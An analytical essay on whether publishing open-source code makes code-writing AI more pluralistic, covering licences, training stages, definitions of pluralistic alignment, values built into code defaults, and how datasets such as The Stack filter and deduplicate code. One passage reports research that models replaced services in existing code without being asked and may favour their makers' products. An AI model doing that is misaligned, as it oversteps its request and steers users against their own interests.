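# Does publishing open-source code make AI systems more pluralistic?

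## The claim and the steps it depends on

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learned to write computer programs largely from code that people had put on the internet. Many programmers resent this use of their work, but others welcome it. One reason they might give is that everyone who publishes code adds something of their own to what the models can write. On that view, publishing code makes AI more pluralistic because a model that has learned from many authors can offer many ways of solving a problem, and an author who works in an unusual way adds another.

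Suppose a programmer writes a small, reusable Python library that reads settings files. Most Python programmers would loop through the file and test each line for the patterns they expect. This programmer instead writes a dozen tiny functions, each of which recognises one thing, such as a number or a quoted phrase, and combines them to read the file. The style is familiar to users of some other languages but less usual in Python. The programmer puts the library on GitHub, a few dozen people use it, and an AI company later trains a model on text that includes it. Someone then asks the model for a program that reads settings files. If the pluralist claim is right, this person is slightly more likely to get something other than the loop because the model was trained on the library.

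### Repositories, licences and training

The library is stored in a GitHub repository, which contains a project's files and the history of changes to them. Anyone can read a public repository, but that doesn't give them permission to reuse the code. The law article *Are ChatGPT and Other Similar Systems the Modern Lernaean Hydras of AI?* (2023) notes that open-source code is not in the public domain, and that the public may use it only because a licence allows this.

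An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share code on stated conditions. A permissive licence, such as MIT or BSD, requires little more than keeping the author's notice. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a work derived from the code to share that work on the same terms. *Histomat of F/OSS* (Hong, 2026) presents the history of copyleft as a series of repairs. Version 2 of the GPL, from 1991, dealt with companies that distributed finished programs but withheld the source code. Version 3, from 2007, dealt with devices whose hardware locks stopped their owners from running modified versions. The AGPL, also from 2007, extended the duty to share source code to companies that run a program as an online service without distributing copies. The database Redis began under the permissive BSD licence, switched to terms that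 were not open source, and then moved to the copyleft AGPL in May 2025 (Willison, 2026).

Companies train a code-writing model in stages, and the first and largest is pre-training. The model receives an enormous collection of text and code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text or code plausibly but is not yet a product.

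Post-training turns the base model into one. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists the usual methods, including training on example instructions with good responses and reinforcement learning from people's preferences between answers. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes another method that is possible with code, in which the model proposes solutions and the training procedure rewards those that pass unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right result. These tests don't measure style, so the loop and the combined functions earn the same reward if both read the settings correctly.

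The programmer's library would be a very small part of a model's training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, puts that model's training text at more than ten trillion tokens, including source code, web pages, reference works and text that other models generated. A library of 5,000 tokens would make up less than one part in two billion.

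### Who welcomes training, and on what grounds

In a widely read post from January 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created Redis and who blogs as antirez, wrote that he feels "great" about language models having ingested his code, because he sees it as a continuation of his lifelong effort at "democratizing code, systems, knowledge". He expects the models to give small teams a chance against bigger companies, as open-source software did in the 1990s, and he wants to publish more code than ever. But he thinks the technology is too important to be in the hands of a few companies. In his view, models that anyone can download, especially Chinese ones, provide enough competition for now, but he sees no guarantee that this will last. In another post, on using AI to rewrite existing software, he argues that small groups can now copy large corporations' systems, as those corporations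 could always afford to do to others.

Sanfilippo's point is about access, which is a different good from pluralism. A model that gave every small team the same competent settings reader would greatly improve access without adding any pluralism. Conversely, a model could have a wide range that only rich firms can pay for. Sanfilippo does care about variety. In a February 2025 essay that Willison quotes, he attacks the advice not to reinvent the wheel, arguing that reinvention is the first step towards "new, different wheels". But he is writing there about how people learn to program, and he does not apply the idea to what models learn from.

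Others who are content to see their code used give similar reasons. Silas S. Brown, who has written accessibility tools for people with visual problems like Brown's own, wants public data, including free software, to be open to anybody who finds it useful. Brown does not much mind if large for-profit companies come between the author and the user. Hong wants companies to train on Hong's code, provided they release the resulting models for everyone to use, study and modify. That condition concerns who owns the models, and a freely released model could still write everything in one style.

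In evidence dated December 2023 to a House of Lords committee studying language models, OpenAI (2024) wrote that AI tools work best if they both take in and represent "the full diversity and breadth of human intelligence and experience". The committee had asked about copyright and about ways to build models without copyrighted material. OpenAI was explaining why it could not do without such material, in which it included "scraps of software code", so it had an interest in praising breadth. Its statement also joins taking in breadth with representing it, but a company can train a model on a great variety of work and still sell one that represents little of it. In the same answer, OpenAI predicted that AI tools would increase the diversity of creative works. That is a claim about what people will go on to make, and the evidence includes no measurement to support it.

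Essays that urge people to "write for the AIs" deal more directly with the individual author. Cowen (2025), in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, advised writers to count AI systems among their readers and to teach them things. In the text HeraldNet carried, he added that persuading a model even slightly increases a writer's influence, because so many people will get their information from AI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen applies the idea to code, reporting in *You Should Write More Online* that Gwern uploads source code to GitHub, with plenty of documentation and examples, so that future models will suit Gwern's own uses better. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen compares writing to voting, with tokens as the currency, and warns that if people's values are not reflected online, "to the AI they don't exist".

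This is the closest any of these writers comes to an argument from pluralism. If what nobody writes down is lost to the models, then every unusual person who writes preserves something. But the motive in both of Branwen's texts is mostly personal influence, and voting is an awkward comparison for a pluralist. An election produces a winner, and the losing minority gets no share of the result even though it took part. Pluralism requires that the minority's way of doing things remain available to those who want it.

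Two other bloggers doubt how far the influence goes. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, argues that a single essay will have very little effect if a model takes something like a weighted average of all its training text, and that on sensitive subjects the company's own later training will outweigh that text. Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, agrees that nobody should hope to shape a model's personality, but thinks ideas can still influence a model, chiefly when other people discuss them, because they then appear many times in the training data. The same would presumably hold for a programming style that others copy, but a library with a few dozen users is less likely to have such an influence.

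Researchers have defended diversity of contribution in general terms. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) calls for pre-training data that represents more voices and communities, especially under-represented languages. In *Common Corpus*, an article on an open training collection, Peszkowska and Tarkowski quote Pierre-Carl Langlais, who works on the collection, as saying that choices about training data decide "what ideology and culture we are going to reproduce". The closest experimental parallel is *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), which found that systems assembled from many people's contributions did better on tasks that probe diverse cultures, values and preferences. In that study, people contributed whole models that remained separate parts of the system, whereas a code library used in pre-training can affect a model only through small changes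 to parameters that every other file in the collection also changes.

### The argument in five premises

Nobody appears to have argued explicitly that code should be published because it makes AI systems more pluralistic, so anyone who wants to test that argument has to reconstruct it from pieces like these. The argument needs five premises.

1. Entry: an AI company collects the code and keeps it in the training set.
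2. Influence: the presence of the code changes what the model does.
3. Widening: the change adds to the range of what the model can write, and does not merely reinforce what is already common.
4. Expression: people who use the model receive some of that range.
5. Value: range gained in this way is pluralism worth having, on terms that the authors of the code can accept.

If all five premises hold, the programmer with the settings library has made AI a little more pluralistic and has some reason to be glad of it. The conclusion does not follow if any premise fails, so moderate confidence in each one leaves fairly low confidence in the whole argument. A reader who gives each of the four factual premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance.

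Published code may not enter the training data, even though companies have already taken so much code. OpenAI reports that it filters its data for quality and removes duplicates, and a filter that judged quality by similarity to popular projects would count against the programmers the argument relies on. Those programmers also can't easily check whether their code was included. The research group AIAL examined the training summaries that providers had published under the EU's AI Act and found that none of them named the specific websites crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

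Published code influences a model in a trivial sense, because every file that stays in the training set helps adjust the parameters. For the argument to work, the code must make a noticeable difference to the model's output. It also matters whether the claim is about one programmer or all of them. A single library could change nothing measurable even if thousands of unusual programmers, by publishing, together change a good deal. The collective claim is much easier to believe, but it gives each programmer a weaker reason to publish, since the others' code would have nearly the same effect without theirs.

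Unlike the essays about influence, this argument requires published code to widen a model's range, and code can influence a model by narrowing it. One more program that reads a settings file line by line, added to the many already in the training data, makes a model slightly more likely to write the same loop. Most published code follows common habits, almost by definition, so publishing typical code may well narrow the model. The argument is most plausible for code that departs from the common pattern, and even then the model has to learn the departure as a usable alternative.

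For Expression, the important distinction is between a model's coverage, the range of solutions it can produce when asked suitably, and its default output, what it produces when the user does not specify how to do the task. A model may be able to write a settings reader out of small combined functions and still produce the loop whenever someone just asks for a settings reader. A user who has never heard of the other style will not know to request it. Alexander's point about later training applies here too. His example is religion, on which companies have an obvious motive to keep their models neutral. Few companies are likely to care how a program reads settings, but post-training could still narrow the style of code unintentionally, for instance if one style passes the tests slightly more often and the rewards accumulate.

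The value of pluralism is a moral premise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should reflect and support the diversity of human beings and their values, and many people will agree. Including programming styles in that diversity is a further step. Some variety, such as twenty insecure ways of storing a password, is not worth preserving for its own sake. How much the premise requires also depends on the meaning of "pluralistic", which can describe the output of one model, the differences between models, or the number of people with a say in how companies build them.

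The last clause of the premise, about terms that authors can accept, draws three moral objections. The first is that a few companies control and profit from models trained on the work of very many people, while pluralistic AI, according to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), requires structures that let many voices shape technical and governance choices. The second is lack of credit, the grievance behind both the lawsuit Doe v. GitHub and a complaint by Justine Tunney (2024), a programmer who asked Claude what code she had written and found that it could not answer. The third is lack of consent, because many authors put their code online for other people to read and build on, and never agreed to let a company train a model on it.

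## What would make a code-writing model pluralistic

Testing the argument for publishing code requires a definition of pluralism that applies to what a model writes. Researchers mostly use the definitions in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three ways a single model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model adopts a particular outlook when a user asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps all three and adds the question of whose judgments define success, which might be those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

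Sorensen and colleagues mostly had opinions and moral questions in mind, but their definitions cover any request and response. Suppose a volunteer at a swimming club asks a model for a program that stores the members' records.

### One request, answered three ways

In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window for a request x as the set W(x) of all reasonable answers, and call a model Overton-pluralistic if its output covers W(x). The volunteer would get a reply describing the advantages of several designs, perhaps a database table with one row per member, a plain file on the club's laptop, and a log that preserves every change. The obvious drawback is length, since most people who ask for a program want only one. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly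 chosen set leads to false balance, in which weak answers appear equal to strong ones.

Steerable pluralism is defined for a set of attributes A, such as values or schools of thought. Given a request x and an attribute a from A, the model must produce a response that faithfully reflects a. For example, if the volunteer says that the records must never leave the club's own computer, the model should write a program that keeps them there. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes invite stereotyping, and *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports something like this in programming. The study added a nationality, a gender and a level of experience to requests, in 18 combinations. Although the prompts were in English, the models' reasoning and code often included greetings such as "Hola" and "Namaste", along with irrelevant references to gender. Mentioning a nationality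 is not a request for such greetings, so users would probably do better to state what the program must do than who they are.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer to a request as a reference population is. If 70 in 100 programmers would choose the table, 20 the file and 10 the log, the model should produce them in those proportions when asked many times. The volunteer, who asks once, will probably get the table.

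Publishing code bears most directly on this third definition. Pre-training pushes a model towards giving each answer as often as it occurs in the training text, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest that adding more text from a population should represent that population better, though they suspect that post-training undoes some of this. But the population here is the people who publish code, weighted by how much they publish. They differ from programmers as a whole, and are very unlike the members of a swimming club. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the more general question of whether the target should be global users, local communities, experts or marginalised groups. It also argues that inequality shapes existing proportions, so a model that copies them may also copy the exclusions behind them.

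### Four layers in which code can differ

How much any of this matters depends on what varies between one program and another. The differences fall roughly into four layers.

| Layer | Choices in the club's program | Who is most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Surface style | Long or short variable names; a loop or small combined functions | Programmers who read the code |
| Library and language | Python and a popular database library, or a less common pair | Programmers who maintain it, and suppliers of libraries |
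| Algorithm or architecture | Overwriting old records or logging every change; one central database or a copy on each device | Whoever runs the program and pays for it |
| Values in defaults | Whether a surname is compulsory, whether a blind member can use the sign-up page, who may change the program | The members |

The settings library from the earlier example differs from the usual loop mainly in surface style, and a little in architecture. These differences matter to programmers, who have to read the code and may prefer one way of working, but the program's users would seldom notice them. An author who publishes a records program that works for people with only one name adds a difference that affects users.

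The layers are not independent, because the choice of library often determines the defaults. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models strongly tend to write Python and rely on widely adopted libraries, and warned that non-experts may trust those choices too much. Django is a widely used Python toolkit for building websites. Willison (2010) objected that its login component built in a distinction between first and last names, without regard for cultural differences. A programmer who chose Django for convenience would also have got its way of handling names.

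Willison was commenting on a list of 40 false assumptions about names by McKenzie (2010), a programmer who had lived in Japan, where many systems refused his name. The assumptions include that everyone has a last name, that names don't change, and that people write them in a single character set. In 2024, for *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) asked six older and newer models to write a function that decides whether a name is valid, 100 times each. They ran the functions on ten diverse names, including some with accents or three parts. GPT-4o's functions accepted the fewest, 4.6 on average, and Llama 2's the most, 6.9. Current models may do better. It's also not always wrong for a program to refuse a name. A digit in a name is usually a typing error, and a club might reasonably accept a few wrongful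 refusals in return for cleaner records, though that means judging whose inconvenience matters more.

In another task, the researchers asked models to write a function that decides who receives a $1,000 emergency payment, given each person's age and profession, but specified no criteria. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's code took age into account 95 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 25 per cent for GPT-4o. Anyone who used one of these functions without reading it would be deciding who gets the money by criteria they hadn't chosen.

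### Whether code carries values

The political theorist Winner (1986) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the design of a technology can settle a dispute within a community before anyone uses it. Winner was responding to the objection that people have values and technologies do not, which a sceptic could also raise about programs. Winner's best-known example is the low road bridges on Long Island, some with nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that twelve-foot buses could not use his parkways, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, away from Jones Beach.

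Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found the story badly supported. The evidence for Moses's intention goes back to two conversations in a biography. The rules for American parkways already excluded buses and other commercial traffic, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep them out, and people could reach the beaches by other roads. If Joerges is right, Winner loses his example, and the wider lesson is that an object's social effects also depend on the rules and alternatives around it. For example, a swimming club's software may require a surname, but people without one can still join if the secretary can enter a dash.

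Winner also gave an example that does not depend on anyone's intention. Buses, buildings and pavements shut disabled people out of public life for decades, and Winner put this down mostly to neglect. Software is more like this case than the story of the bridges. When programmers exclude people with one name or people who cannot see the screen, it is usually because they did not think of them.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a similar argument about software. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he argues that code regulates people because it determines what they can do online and what others can find out about them. He compares two ways of proving one's age to a website. One certifies only that the visitor is an adult, while the other also reveals the visitor's name, address and citizenship. The club makes a similar choice on a smaller scale when it decides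 whether to store a member's date of birth or just a note that the member is over 18. Lessig (1999), in *The Code Is the Law*, adds that open code is transparent to those who can read it, as statutes are to lawyers. So one of the values at stake is whether members can inspect the program that holds their records.

Post (2000), in *What Larry Doesn't Get*, accepts that code embeds fundamental values but denies that society should therefore choose code collectively. He compares code to the English language, whose grammar and vocabulary also shape social life. Nobody wants a ministry to plan English, and Post thinks it develops best through many uncoerced individual choices. He wants software to develop the same way, with many designs for people to choose from.

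Post disagrees with Lessig about who should decide, which doesn't refute the claim that code carries values. Post's argument also depends on people having real alternatives. The volunteer who can't read code, and who gets one design from a model without hearing of any others, hasn't made the kind of choice Post was defending. Someone who shares Post's distrust of collective planning therefore has a reason to want models that offer a range of designs.

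Code carries values in the modest sense that a design used in a particular setting serves some people and purposes better than others. This is often true of defaults but rarely of surface style.

### A definition, and what it leaves out

A code-writing model is pluralistic about a task to the degree that it can write competent versions of the reasonable approaches, those versions differ in ways people care about, and people who would prefer one of them can get it, even if they could not have named it beforehand.

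Pluralism in this sense requires more than variety. If a model produced a hundred versions of the records program that differed only in their variable names, no club would be better served. Pluralism also differs from the democratized access that Sanfilippo welcomed.

Nor is it the same as value pluralism in ethics, the doctrine that there are several basic values and that they do not reduce to one. Many who hold it also believe that no common scale exists on which to trade these values against each other. A person could reject all this and still want a pluralistic model, simply because clubs, hospitals and banks need different programs. But the doctrine does affect how anyone should measure pluralism. To rank models by a single number, a tester needs what Sorensen and colleagues call a commensurating function, for example

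score = w₁ × speed + w₂ × privacy + w₃ × accessibility.

The weights fix how much privacy a given gain in speed is worth, which those philosophers think nobody can do. A tester who wants to avoid this can report each measure separately and rank one model above another only if the first is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Several models may then share the top place, because each is better than the others at something.

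### Hard cases

A model with wide coverage but a uniform default output satisfies the steerable definition. An experienced programmer might be happy with it, but the volunteer would only receive the default. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticizes all three definitions on related grounds, because they assess a set of responses no individual user encounters.

Website accessibility shows how large the gap can be. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites from plain-language descriptions of features. The agents ran on recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5. Of the 90 sites, 80 got a perfect score for working as requested, but none was fully accessible to people with disabilities, and every one had text or other elements with too little colour contrast. When the researchers repeated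 24 of the builds with general accessibility instructions, the average accessibility score rose from 88.06 to 92.13. The models could therefore do better than their defaults, but their coverage was also limited, since the new sites still broke some accessibility rules and their average score for working as requested fell by 19 points.

Huq and colleagues point out that many users won't know to request accessibility, so a model could first ask, for instance, whether any members use a screen reader. Arunasalam and colleagues recommend that assistants ask about users' values in this way, and found that the models they tested rarely did. Because questions take up the user's time, it makes sense for the model to ask only about defaults that affect people and to choose variable names itself.

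A model that picked a design at random for each request would produce more varied output, and it would satisfy the distributional definition if it picked in the right proportions. It would still fail the volunteer, because the variation would be unrelated to what the club needs. Arunasalam and colleagues make this point with shopping. If 60 per cent of people would buy the greener product, an assistant should find out what its own user prefers, rather than buy that product 60 per cent of the time for everyone. Some of the variation in current models' output is useless in the same way. When Huq and colleagues ran the same configuration more than once, the websites differed in accessibility, so whether a blind person could use a page depended partly on chance.

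Competition between models could make the market pluralistic even if no single model was. That would help people who know how the models differ and are free to switch, but an employee whose company has bought one model gets one set of habits. A group of models can also differ from each other and still not cover what people want. In the study by Arunasalam and colleagues, at least some of the six models differed significantly from each other on 27 of 30 tasks, yet on 21 tasks every model differed significantly from the American participants. Some differences may also serve the seller. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models favoured particular cloud companies and even replaced services in existing code without being asked, and sets out to measure whether models also favour their own makers' products. If each model steered its users towards its maker,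 users would have little choice despite the variety in the market.

The last difficulty is that some traditions are bad. Programmers have often stored passwords as readable text, and a model that learned from their code can presumably do so too. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive though inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions for safety. Storing readable passwords could qualify through popularity alone, so the safety restriction has to exclude it. But a company might use the same restriction to exclude practices that are merely unfamiliar. The objection to readable passwords doesn't depend on taste, because a thief who copied the database could read them. There is no similar objection to a settings reader made of small combined functions. A model can also avoid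 recommending a practice and still recognise it, which a programmer repairing an old system needs in order to find the readable passwords.

### Where uniformity is better

Security is one area where most people should want models to agree. Few programmers can judge whether an encryption method they invented is sound, whereas many experts have looked for flaws in the standard ones. Uniformity is also risky, because a flaw in a library that everybody uses exposes everybody at once. That is a reason to keep several well-examined libraries in use, but models should still agree that passwords must not be stored in readable form.

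Shared conventions are useful because people gain from making the same choice, even when the alternatives are equally good. Arunasalam and colleagues asked models to standardise a list of dates in mixed formats. Three of the models preferred to put the day first, while two usually put the month first, as did 70 per cent of the American participants. Either order works, but if records mix them, nobody can tell whether 04/05 is in April or May. Post similarly observes that speakers can communicate more when they adopt compatible language rules. In a programming project, a common style lets a newcomer read everyone's code, and a model that introduced a new style in each file would make that harder.

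Uniformity in one layer can support pluralism in another. Lessig credits the internet's basic protocols with protecting free speech because they move data between networks without regard to its content or sender. The accessibility guidelines that Huq and colleagues used are also a single set of rules, meant to let people with very different disabilities use the same websites.

Conventions risk outlasting the reasons for them. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* describes a possible feedback loop in which models favour the dominant tools and so make them more dominant. Winner observed that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that their early choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. Separate columns for first and last names are a small example. They save each programmer from thinking about names, but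 site after site may reject the name of a person who has only one. A single free-text field for the whole name would be just as uniform and would turn away fewer people.

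## Which published code reaches a training set

The argument for publishing code depends on AI companies collecting the code and keeping it for training. Few companies explain how they choose code, so the best test is a dataset whose makers do. The largest such dataset is *The Stack v3*, a collection of code from GitHub released in 2026 by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The full corpus contains 113.7 terabytes (TB) of source code in 770 programming languages, from 224 million repositories. The training set that Hugging Face selected from it contains 15.9 TB, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, in 713 languages from 173 million repositories.

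About three in four repositories therefore contributed at least one file. That average covers everything from student exercises to large professional projects, so an unusual library's chance of inclusion could be higher or lower. Suppose the programmer from the opening example put the settings library on GitHub in 2023 under the MIT licence, and eleven people have starred it since. A star is GitHub's version of a bookmark and a common measure of popularity.

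### The crawl

Hugging Face combined a list of repositories from a public record of GitHub activity with one from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. Repositories didn't need stars to be on either list. The preview of the training set includes a navigation bar exercise and a weekend project with a Portuguese name, both with no stars. The crawler downloaded the latest version of each repository, without its history, and finished on 7 August 2025. By then, GitHub held a lot of code that AI models had helped to write.

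Stars did matter for forks, which are copies of a repository that other users make, usually to change it. Hugging Face downloaded a fork only if it had at least five stars. This excluded many unchanged copies, but also forks that rebuilt a popular project differently and that few people noticed.

The corpus lacks the contents of 28.3 billion of the 43.9 billion files that Hugging Face listed. The crawler never captured 13.5 billion of these, for example because they were larger than 5 megabytes or were not text. The other 14.8 billion were text, but the detection software could not identify their language. Many of these are data files, but a program in a language that only its inventor uses would probably be among them too.

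BigCode, an open research project run by the same company and the software firm ServiceNow, built version 2 of the dataset from a different source, the Software Heritage archive (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). The archive also covers other sites, but the team extracted only GitHub repositories. Neither version, then, includes a library that its author keeps solely on a personal website. Version 2 yielded about 550 billion training tokens, a ninth of version 3's total. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a summary of the new release, a bug had removed more files from version 2 than its makers intended.

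BigCode also collected manuals for programming libraries, starting from lists of the most popular libraries. Version 2 could include the code of a library with a few dozen users, but probably not its manual.

### Licences

To identify a file's licence, Hugging Face scans documents with names such as LICENSE or README and applies what it finds to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. It keeps permissively licensed files and those for which the scan finds no licence. It excludes copyleft and other non-permissive files, even from the full corpus. The settings library stays unless its author has asked for its removal.

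It is strange that the dataset includes unlicensed code but excludes copyleft code. As *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out, a file without a licence gives the public no right to reuse it. The GPL gives that right, on condition that people share what they derive from the code. Lozhkov and colleagues said they left copyleft code out of version 2 because they were unsure how its community felt about training and because there was relatively little of it.

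A small volume of code can still matter for pluralism. People often choose copyleft out of conviction about how software should work, so the rule removes code from a community with its own projects and habits rather than a random sample. The Linux kernel and the text editor Emacs are both under the GPL. Hugging Face also notes that permissive licences are far less common for code in some languages than in others. The creator of Redis welcomes training, but the current version should still be missing because Redis moved to the AGPL three months before the crawl ended. Copies of older versions under the BSD licence could remain in other repositories.

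A rule that admits only permissive licences removes much more. BigCode used such a rule for version 1 of The Stack, in 2022. According to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*, the project downloaded 92.36 TB and had 28 TB left after selecting file types. *The Stack*, the paper on that version, describes a final dataset of 3.1 TB, so the licence rule apparently removed almost nine-tenths of the 28 TB. Most of the removed code was probably unlicensed, given how little copyleft code there is. Unlicensed code probably comes largely from beginners and from people who publish for their own convenience. Much of it may be poor, but these people are also the least likely to follow the conventions of professional projects.

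### Duplicates

*Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 70 per cent of the files on GitHub are clones. If nobody removed the clones, a training set might contain a thousand copies of a popular file for each copy of the settings library.

The Stack's method starts by cutting every file into overlapping sequences of five tokens. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two files, the similarity of the files is

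J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. Computing this for every pair of files would take far too long. A technique called MinHash instead puts all possible sequences in a random order and notes which of a file's sequences comes first. The chance that two files have the same first sequence is equal to J. The program repeats this with 256 random orders, and the share of them on which two files agree is its estimate of J. Files with an estimate of at least 0.7 go into the same group, and one file from each group stays in the training set.

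Two files that each contain 100 distinct sequences must share at least 83 to reach the threshold, since 83/117 is about 0.71 and 82/118 is just below 0.70. Changing one token alters up to five sequences, so changing four well-separated tokens in a copy of such a short file could leave only 80 shared sequences, and the copy would count as a new file.

Hugging Face keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars. It breaks ties by choosing the repository with the most forks, then one with a permissive licence, then the older one. If nobody has copied the settings library, it stays. If a project with 4,000 stars has copied it, Hugging Face keeps that project's copy and removes the author's own. This affects credit but hardly changes the range of code in the training set. The range shrinks more if the popular project adapted the code to its own conventions, because only the adapted version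 remains.

On balance, deduplication helps unusual code a great deal, because it gives a thousand near-copies of one file the same weight as a single copy of another. It also benefits whoever trains the model, since *The Stack* found that removing near-duplicates clearly improved small models in every experiment.

Some companies deduplicate less strictly. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that keeps about half the files in each group of near-copies, again favouring those with more stars, so a group of a thousand would be cut to about 500.

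Deduplication cannot remove coding conventions. If ten thousand programmers independently write a loop that reads a settings file line by line, their programs do the same thing in the same way but share few exact sequences, so deduplication keeps nearly all of them. The model still trains on the loop thousands of times and on the combined functions rarely. Chopra found that some literal copying also survives, because the method compares whole files. In a deduplicated collection, a median of 4.5 per cent of a repository's source code still lay inside passages that also occurred in its other files.

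Some companies now include each project's history in training sets to teach models how programmers edit code, which brings back repetition in another form. Chopra measured 306 randomly chosen active repositories and 25 mature ones. The median size of the current text was about 1.6 megabytes in the active repositories and 19 in the mature ones, a ratio of 12 to 1. All the versions of all the files came to a median of 19 times the current code in the active repositories and 89 times in the mature ones. Multiplying these medians gives a rough ratio of 56 to 1 for the full histories, so training on every version would shift weight heavily towards long-established projects.

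Running BigCode's deduplication program across the versions left about two copies of the current code in both kinds of project, which would roughly restore the original balance. Chopra knew of no published dataset whose makers had done this. The program also ignored dates when it chose which version to keep, so the current version survived for only about half the files in typical repositories. A model could therefore learn an early design that its author had since rejected. Sorting the files newest first raised the share of files whose current version survived to 94 per cent.

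### Quality filters and the balance of languages

Deduplication reduced version 3 from 113.7 to 99.3 TB, and the remaining steps reduced it to 15.9 TB. Hugging Face drops automatically generated files, files with very long lines, files full of encoded data, and files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters. It also limits the total amount of some bulky formats, such as HTML.

None of these tests measures popularity or how the author solved the problem, and the settings library would pass them all. But they are not perfectly neutral, because programs in APL, which uses special symbols in place of words, could fail the test for letters.

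Another step replaces names, email addresses, passwords and similar details with placeholders. This protects people and usually has little effect on what a model can learn about programming. However, test data for a membership program might lose the one-word names that made it useful.

Version 2 shows most clearly how such filters change the balance of languages. The table compares the deduplicated files with those BigCode used to train its model StarCoder2-15B. It gives shares of the total for 32 popular languages, calculated from the sizes that Lozhkov and colleagues report.

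| Language | Share after deduplication | Share in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 37.5% | 5.2% |
| JavaScript | 17.3% | 10.4% |
| Java | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Python | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Lua | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Haskell | 0.08% | 0.22% |

Small languages gained share because the largest ones shrank. Haskell's share almost tripled, which matters for the example because Haskell programmers often build file readers by combining small functions. A model may learn that style mainly from their code, and the Python library then adds evidence that the style also works in Python.

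BigCode took a smaller share of pull requests from repositories that had more of them, explicitly for the sake of diversity. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, together with the discussion about it. Lozhkov and colleagues kept 80 per cent of pull requests from repositories that had only one, lowered the rate steadily to 10 per cent for repositories with 1,000, and took about 100 from any repository with more. A project with 1,000 pull requests would outweigh a project with one by about 125 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1.

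### More selective recipes

The Stack is a general collection, but other developers select code more narrowly. *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh, 2026) used only permissively licensed repositories with more than 500 stars. That left about 120,000 repositories in Python and 45,000 in Java, and would have excluded the settings library, which has eleven stars. The paper's model was a small research model, so this is weak evidence of what large companies do, but it shows that a popularity threshold can completely exclude the people the pluralist argument depends on.

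The chip company NVIDIA selects code by structure in a recipe for midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim is to teach models how the files in a project depend on each other. The recipe therefore keeps a repository only if at least 20 per cent of its code files import another file from it, or 10 per cent for the language Ruby. This removes collections of scripts and exercises. It would also remove the settings library if the author had put all the functions in a single file, but would keep it if the author had divided them among five files and one of these imported another. Pull requests, which form a separate part of the mixture, must come from repositories with at least ten stars.

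NVIDIA also changes the balance of programming languages. In the repository data, Singhal and colleagues raised Python's share from 23.5 to 31.0 per cent and lowered Dart's from 3.1 to 1.4, Scala's from 1.0 to 0.4 and Lua's from 0.5 to 0.3. They left out Shell, R and Swift because software has difficulty tracing links between files in those languages. Scala has a well-known library for building file readers by combining functions, so lowering its share would reduce one source of code in that style.

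For the second tier of UltraData-Code, Tu and colleagues selected files with visible problem-solving logic. They used a language model to label 50,000 files in each of 11 programming languages by main role, then trained smaller classifiers on those labels to sort the rest. Among Python files, 52.8 per cent were general tools and only 3.7 per cent mainly implemented algorithms, though files with other roles could qualify if they contained enough problem-solving logic. Another classifier, trained on a model's ratings, scored how well each file was written. Code in an unfamiliar style might well score lower, but the researchers did not test for that.

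After training on 10 billion tokens, a small model that used the selected code solved 7.8 percentage points more problems on one standard programming test than a model that used the broad collection. Results like this give companies a strong reason to select their training code. But the test checks whether programs give the right answers, so a selection method could improve the score while narrowing the range of styles, and nobody using that test would notice.

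### Code that models rewrite

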